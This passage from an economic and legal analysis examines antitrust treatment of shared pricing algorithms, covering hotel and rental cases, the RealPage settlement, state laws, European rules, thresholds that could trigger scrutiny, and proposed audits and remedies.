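The Las Vegas guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow it. On appeal they dropped this claim but kept a second one, that the separate licences between Cendyn and each hotel had together raised prices. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the second claim. It reasoned that a licence requires a hotel to pay and Cendyn to provide software, but doesn't limit what the hotel may charge. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from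 the same firm that gamblers like to sleep late, each still wants to win the others' guests.

The judges also held that antitrust law gives courts no way to evaluate independent contracts "in the aggregate". So if every hotel in a town independently buys the same tool, the last licence is as lawful as the first. The adoption rate therefore has no legal weight of its own, although economists treat it as the main warning sign.

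The comparison with market research works for facts about guests but less well for advice on prices. In the pricing model of Jo and colleagues, following its predictions is sometimes a firm's best choice only if its rival has the same predictions, because the rival is then less likely to undercut it. Sharing a source of predictions can therefore change how profitable it is to compete hard.

The Ninth Circuit left two questions open in footnotes. The result might have been different if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among them, and the court didn't decide whether a firm restrains trade by handing over binding control of its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

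The Third Circuit revived a lawsuit by Atlantic City hotel guests in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), decided on 29 July. The guests had kept the claim that the Las Vegas guests dropped, and they also alleged that the software processed the competing hotels' private, real-time prices and occupancy together. A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels, the "rim" that joins the spokes of a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

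Rivals don't break the law merely by acting alike, so courts look for "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. The judges relied on three kinds: the hotels had a motive after years of losses, they acted against their own interest by keeping rates high while rooms were empty, and they gave private data to a company that served their rivals. According to the guests, Cendyn told hotels to override a recommendation only in extreme circumstances and scored them on how often they did. A former Cendyn executive had also advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

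The judges gave most weight to the second factor, because casino-hotels earn far more from gambling than from rooms and should want their rooms full. They wrote that "we can think of no other explanation" than that the hotels counted on one another not to cut rates. The two-firm example suggests another, that a program designed for ordinary hotels might ignore gambling revenue. Suppose each unit sold also brings in 3 from gambling. The competitive price falls from 4 to 2, and each firm earns 50. If the program ignores gambling and recommends 4 to both firms, sales drop by a fifth and each firm earns 56, almost as much as the 56.25 it could earn if the two colluded perfectly.

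Either firm could then earn 60.5 by cutting its price to 2.5, so it would still be odd if neither ever did. The records of overrides are therefore more informative than the prices, which are ambiguous evidence anyway. The guests say the hotels charged 25% more for rooms in 2022 than in 2019, but consumer prices rose by about 14% over those years. Occupancy fell after 2017, but a large new casino-hotel opened in 2018.

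The ruling only lets the guests go on to gather evidence, so the judges took their allegations as true. The judges agreed that rivals who use the same spreadsheet formulas aren't conspiring. They saw this case as different because Cendyn allegedly combined the hotels' private data and used it to give them prices that each hotel trusted the others not to undercut.

Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims can survive if rivals fed private data into a common pool, and fail if they didn't. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the Third Circuit's ruling could lead to Supreme Court review. The rulings are easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest, because the Las Vegas guests alleged no pooling and dropped the claim on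 which the Atlantic City guests won.

But there is disagreement about what pooling data proves. The trial judge in Las Vegas reasoned that using all customers' data for research doesn't in itself reveal one customer's secrets to another. Harrington also thinks that sharing data shouldn't count as a plus factor, since it can be profitable for a firm whatever its rivals do.

The same factor could apply to some users of general-purpose models. Jo and colleagues point out that a firm that gives up accuracy to match its rival's predictions could count as acting against its own interest. An email from a manager explaining such a choice would be useful evidence, but few managers are likely to write one.

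### What RealPage agreed to

Settlements are more detailed than rulings. The US government sued RealPage in 2024 and filed a proposed settlement in November 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement would bar RealPage's software from using competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage could still train its models on such data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases.

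The settlement also bars RealPage from training its current models to estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. Future models trained on private data can estimate effects only for the whole nation. As an exception, landlords with too little history of their own may use another owner's data from a different metropolitan area.

Other terms concern delegation. RealPage may not make it hard for a landlord to reject a recommended rent, and each landlord must choose its own settings for accepting rents automatically. Any limit on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, a response to the government's allegation that built-in "guardrails" tended to push rents above the competitive level. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

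The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asks how limits on data would stop RealPage from recommending rents above the market level. The question is a good one because Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of joint pricing among users of LRO, which the government had described as less dependent on rivals' data. However, the Justice Department notes that landlords entered data into LRO by hand and that the data sometimes included private information about competitors. LRO therefore isn't a clean test of what happens when rivals' data isn't pooled.

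In May 2026 the government was still defending its settlement with RealPage in court (Perlman 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). RealPage had promised to follow the terms in the meantime. Judges have approved separate settlements with two landlords, Greystar in March (Fowler 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*) and LivCor by July (Mealey's 2026, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*). The Justice Department (2025) had already obtained a stricter promise from a third landlord, Cortland, which can't use any outside pricing software that relies on other companies' private data or pools information across owners.

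### State laws, federal bills and Europe

Changes to California's antitrust law took effect on 1 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* quotes the law's definition of a common pricing algorithm, which covers any method used by two or more people that "uses competitor data to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price". The data can be public. A chatbot arguably fits this definition if two shops paste in each other's advertised prices and ask it for pricing advice.

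But using such a tool breaks the law only if the user or supplier is part of a conspiracy or coerces somebody into adopting the recommended price. The amendment also helps plaintiffs, who no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent conduct.

New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, goes further but covers only rented homes. It forbids landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software that combines prices, supply or lease dates from two or more owners. The law requires no proof of an agreement in the usual sense, and it treats private and public data alike. RealPage challenged it in federal court in November 2025 as a restriction on speech.

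Senator Amy Klobuchar's Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act would presume a price-fixing agreement when competitors share sensitive data through a pricing algorithm to raise prices. A narrower bill, the End Rent Fixing Act, targets landlords. Neither has passed, and both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

The European Union has no law specifically on common pricing algorithms. Its general ban on collusion covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, which makes it somewhat broader than Section 1. In Eturas (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system messaged the agencies using it to announce a cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the software. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court may presume that agencies which knew of the message took part in a concerted practice, unless they objected openly or reported it. A firm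 that knows what a shared program does to everyone's prices can therefore be liable. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also warn against exchanging sensitive information through a shared pricing tool.

None of this clearly covers a supplier that raises prices without its clients' knowledge. Britain comes closer, because its Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes without finding that any firm broke the law. Germany gave its cartel office a similar power in 2023. Harrington and Ortner quote the British authority's 2018 warning that a single algorithm used by enough of an industry might create the ability and incentive to raise prices.

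### Numbers that already trigger scrutiny

Competition and financial regulators already use numerical thresholds to decide which firms to examine, and scholars have proposed others for common owners.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | What it is meant to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US merger guidelines (2023) | A merger that adds over 100 points to the HHI, and leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market | Two rivals coming under one owner |
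| Elhauge's proposal (2016) | Share purchases that produce an MHHI above 2,500 and a delta above 200 | Common owners weakening competition |
| Posner, Scott Morton and Weyl's proposal (2017) | An investor with shares in several rivals holds over 1% of the industry | The same |
| EU rules on critical technology suppliers | Many or important financial firms depend on one supplier that is hard to replace | Failures that spread through the financial system |
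| UK rules on critical third parties | A supplier's failure could threaten financial stability or confidence | The same |

The merger thresholds are the best established. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in February 2025 that the 2023 merger guidelines would stay in effect. Crossing a threshold creates a presumption of harm, which the companies can try to rebut. The presumption makes sense for a merger because one owner permanently controls both firms' decisions and wants their combined profit to be high.

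A shared model may influence only some decisions, and clients can drop it. If two of three equal rivals use the same pricing agent, they would cross the 100-point line on the overlap index when both follow its advice on 4.5% of decisions. If they accept advice independently of each other, each would need to accept only about one recommendation in five. A threshold that low would flag almost any shared tool in a small market.

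The 30% share threshold transfers better, if it refers to the combined share of client firms that let the same supplier set their prices. In the many-firm version of the running example, clients with 30% of the market who priced as a cartel would raise their own price by 9% and the average price by about 3%. Below that share, even a supplier that deliberately coordinated its clients' prices could do little harm, though a supplier above it might still do nothing wrong.

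Einer Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, took his thresholds from the merger guidelines then in force. Applying them to shared models would also bring in the MHHI's dependence on prices, though that matters less for screening than for studying causes.

Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl proposed a rule that investors could follow without calculating a concentration index. An investor would either own less than 1% of a concentrated industry or hold shares in only one firm in it. Applied literally to AI models, this would force each developer to choose one airline, one bank and one supermarket chain as clients. But the proposal exempts index funds that commit to being purely passive, and a similar exemption is worth adopting for developers that don't choose their clients' pricing objectives, combine their data or watch their prices.

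Financial rules come closest to covering AI suppliers by name. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors consider how many financial firms rely on a supplier for important functions, how large those firms are and how easily they could switch. The first-stage cut-offs are around a tenth of the firms in a category, or of their assets. In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models. In Britain the Treasury designates suppliers, but by January 2026 it had not named any, and a parliamentary committee criticised the delay.

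These rules cover service failures, but the danger from shared advice arises while the service is working. When ChatGPT failed in the outages described earlier, stock prices became less volatile and moved together less. A designated supplier has to prove that it can withstand attacks and recover from breakdowns, but it could pass every check while giving all its clients the same bad advice. The method of designation is still useful because it measures how heavily firms rely on a supplier for a particular function, which is closer to delegation than market share is.

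### Three triggers and three cases

Every airline might use the same general chatbot, two of the three petrol stations in a town might use one pricing agent, or all the employers in an industry might screen applicants with the same software.

An authority could begin with the supplier's overall share of the AI market. This is the easiest trigger to apply, because new estimates come out every few months. Share also matters because a mistake by a supplier with many clients can affect many industries at once. But this trigger would flag the airlines' chatbot even if staff only used it to summarise maintenance reports, and it would miss the petrol stations. A large share is a better reason to require a developer to keep dated records of model versions and updates than to suspect it of wrongdoing. Those records would help later investigations.

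The adoption rate within one market fits the theory better. If the supplier works for its clients jointly, each new client makes a high price easier to sustain. In a three-firm version of the running example, if the two petrol stations fully coordinated and the third didn't, the two would charge 4.70 and the third 4.17, compared with 4 each under full competition. If the agent gave each client's profit a weight of only 0.1 when advising the other, the two would charge about 4.06.

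So the same adoption rate of two in three can come with a price rise of 17% or 1.5%. In Harrington and Ortner's model, the average price would not rise even if every firm adopted. The current adoption rate can also be a poor predictor of later adoption. In the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Many did at first, but adoption fell as they gained experience. The algorithms colluded with one another, but there was only limited evidence of higher prices when participants could choose whether to use them.

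The third possible trigger is delegated pricing with pooled data. It would apply where rivals usually carry out one supplier's recommendations and the supplier uses their private records to advise their competitors. The rental evidence is strongest for this arrangement, and after the two appeal rulings, American law is most likely to apply to it. The airlines would not face scrutiny under this trigger, but the petrol stations would if their agent pooled data.

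This trigger would miss a supplier that coordinates its clients using only public prices, which are all it would need to coordinate petrol stations. It would also miss shared errors. If every airline asked the chatbot for fares and it overestimated demand on the same routes for all of them, the airlines would not have pooled any data. Suppliers could also avoid the trigger by writing the data limits into a contract without changing how they design their recommendations.

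| Case | Supplier's overall share | Adoption rate in the market | Delegated pricing with pooled data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot used by every airline | Flags it | Flags it | Ignores it, even if it gives biased fare advice |
| Pricing agent at two of three petrol stations | Misses it | Flags it | Flags it if the agent pools private data |
| Hiring screen used across an industry | Depends on the vendor's size | Flags it | Ignores it unless the tool also recommends pay |

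The hiring screen's most likely harm is that the same applicants are rejected everywhere, which doesn't mean that employers compete less. Employment regulators are better placed than antitrust agencies to investigate that harm. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, whatever their market share. If the vendor also used the employers' payroll records to recommend salaries, it would resemble RealPage, with workers in place of tenants.

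### Investigating too much or too little

Truth on the Market's *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements* (2025) argues that lawsuits and state laws could deter companies from developing useful algorithms, and compares such intervention to price controls. The price-control comparison fits the RealPage settlement poorly, because landlords can still charge what they like. The concern about deterrence is more serious. A small landlord without an analyst may lose more from a ban on shared data than a large one that can hire analysts.

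The second argument is about proof. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) explains that American law tolerates tacit collusion because any rule against it would also punish efficient behaviour. Parallel prices are ambiguous evidence, and the obvious remedies, such as having judges set prices, do more harm than good. Sethi argues that pricing algorithms ease both problems. An algorithm behaves more predictably than a manager, so a court can examine it and, if necessary, order it changed.

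A stricter trigger for scrutiny can flag fewer harmless markets but miss more harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, rivals share a supplier in 1,000 local markets, and this softens competition in 50 of them. A trigger based on adoption alone might flag 45 of the 50, along with 570 of the 950 harmless markets, so only 7% of the flagged markets would have a problem. Requiring delegated pricing and pooled data might flag 30 of the 50 and 38 of the harmless markets. The share with a problem would rise to 44%, but the authority would miss 20 harmful markets instead of 5.

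The better trigger depends on what action it leads to. If software sets the rents of 10,000 flats in a town and coordination adds $25 a month to each, as Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for 2019, tenants lose $3 million a year. At a 7% chance of coordination, the expected loss is about $210,000 a year. That would justify a letter asking the vendor who its clients are, how often they follow its advice and whose data it uses, but probably not a full investigation.

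An authority could therefore send such a letter when firms with more than 30% of a local market let one supplier set their prices, and reserve a full investigation for cases with pooled data, pressure on firms not to override the supplier's prices, or prices that rise with adoption. The 30% threshold is a judgment, and not every authority has the legal basis to send the letter. This approach would also miss harm that doesn't come from sharing. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, show that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can raise prices in a competitive market, and they instead propose regulating when and how firms set prices.

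### Remedies short of a ban

Keeping clients' data separate is the remedy with the most support so far. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal find that sharing rivals' data lowers overall welfare when one third party designs the algorithms and raises it when firms design their own. This supports requiring data separation of shared suppliers, but it is evidence against a general ban on using competitors' information.

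Separation can also be incomplete. A model trained on several landlords' data could underestimate how many tenants one of them would lose by raising its rent alone, even if the data is twelve months old and doesn't show which buildings are half empty today. The settlement also restricts the use of rent data in training, which may do more than the ageing rule to prevent this error.

Harrington suggests auditing an algorithm by comparing the prices it recommends at different adoption rates. If more adoption raises the price in most states of demand, the supplier has probably designed the algorithm for a cartel. In the example with weak and strong submarkets, an independent supplier's tool would raise the price where demand is strong and lower it where demand is weak, while a cartel's tool could raise it in both. The audit could wrongly flag an independent supplier if demand were slightly above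 average in 80% of submarkets and far below average in the rest, because its tool would raise prices in that 80%. Auditors should therefore also compare the average price across submarkets at each adoption rate.

Another kind of audit checks whether a firm is passing up profit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) both base tests on regret. One version, swap regret, is the profit a firm would have gained by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. In the running example, it is zero when both firms charge 4, about 1.1 per round when both charge 5, and 4.5 when both charge 6. Harrington and Ortner's independent supplier, which recommends 2.5 and 5.5, leaves its clients with a regret of 0.28. A test that passes algorithms with a regret of up to 0.5 and fails those above 1 would pass that supplier, along with firms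 that both charge 4, and fail firms that both charge 5 or both charge 6.

This kind of test doesn't require an agreement, and a firm can pass it whatever its rivals do. It would also catch high prices that result from a shared mistake. The difficulty is the amount of data it may need. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives an upper limit that grows with the square of the number of prices and shrinks as the algorithm tries each one more often. With five prices, each tried at least 10% of the time, and a tolerance of 5% of the highest price, the limit is more than four million rounds, before a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. A ride-hailing company could supply that much data, but a hotel that reprices daily could not.

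Auditors can't rely only on searching an algorithm's code for threats to punish price cuts, because *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that high prices can arise between algorithms that never make such threats. Testing the algorithm on simulated inputs can also miss problems, because it may behave differently on inputs the auditors didn't try. A general-purpose model is even harder to audit, since each client's instructions effectively create a different pricing algorithm.

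A supplier may raise prices without its clients' request, approval or knowledge. Harrington and Weinstein's 2025 working paper, *A Remedy for Third-Party Pricing Algorithms*, is about this kind of harm, which is the hardest to reach under Section 1 because the clients haven't agreed to anything. Any remedy has to constrain how the supplier designs its recommendations. For example, a rule could require the supplier to recommend the price that is best for each client individually, given what its rivals charge. In the running example, the supplier could then recommend 3 and 5 but not 2.5 and 5.5. The rule would remove a cartel markup, but it would also forbid the extra responsiveness that benefits customers where demand is weak. Harrington has criticised some earlier proposals for ignoring such lost efficiencies and possibly failing to prevent the harm anyway.

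Requiring rivals to use different suppliers would protect customers if the suppliers' models erred independently, but models from different developers share many of their mistakes. Laboratory results also weaken the case for a general rule, because adding a second supplier raised prices in some of Lee's simulated markets.

Such a rule would also be hard to apply. Two petrol stations could comply by buying from different vendors whose agents were built on the same model, or on near copies of it. A rule might work better if it required vendors to set up each client's tool separately, with its own objective, data and schedule for testing prices.
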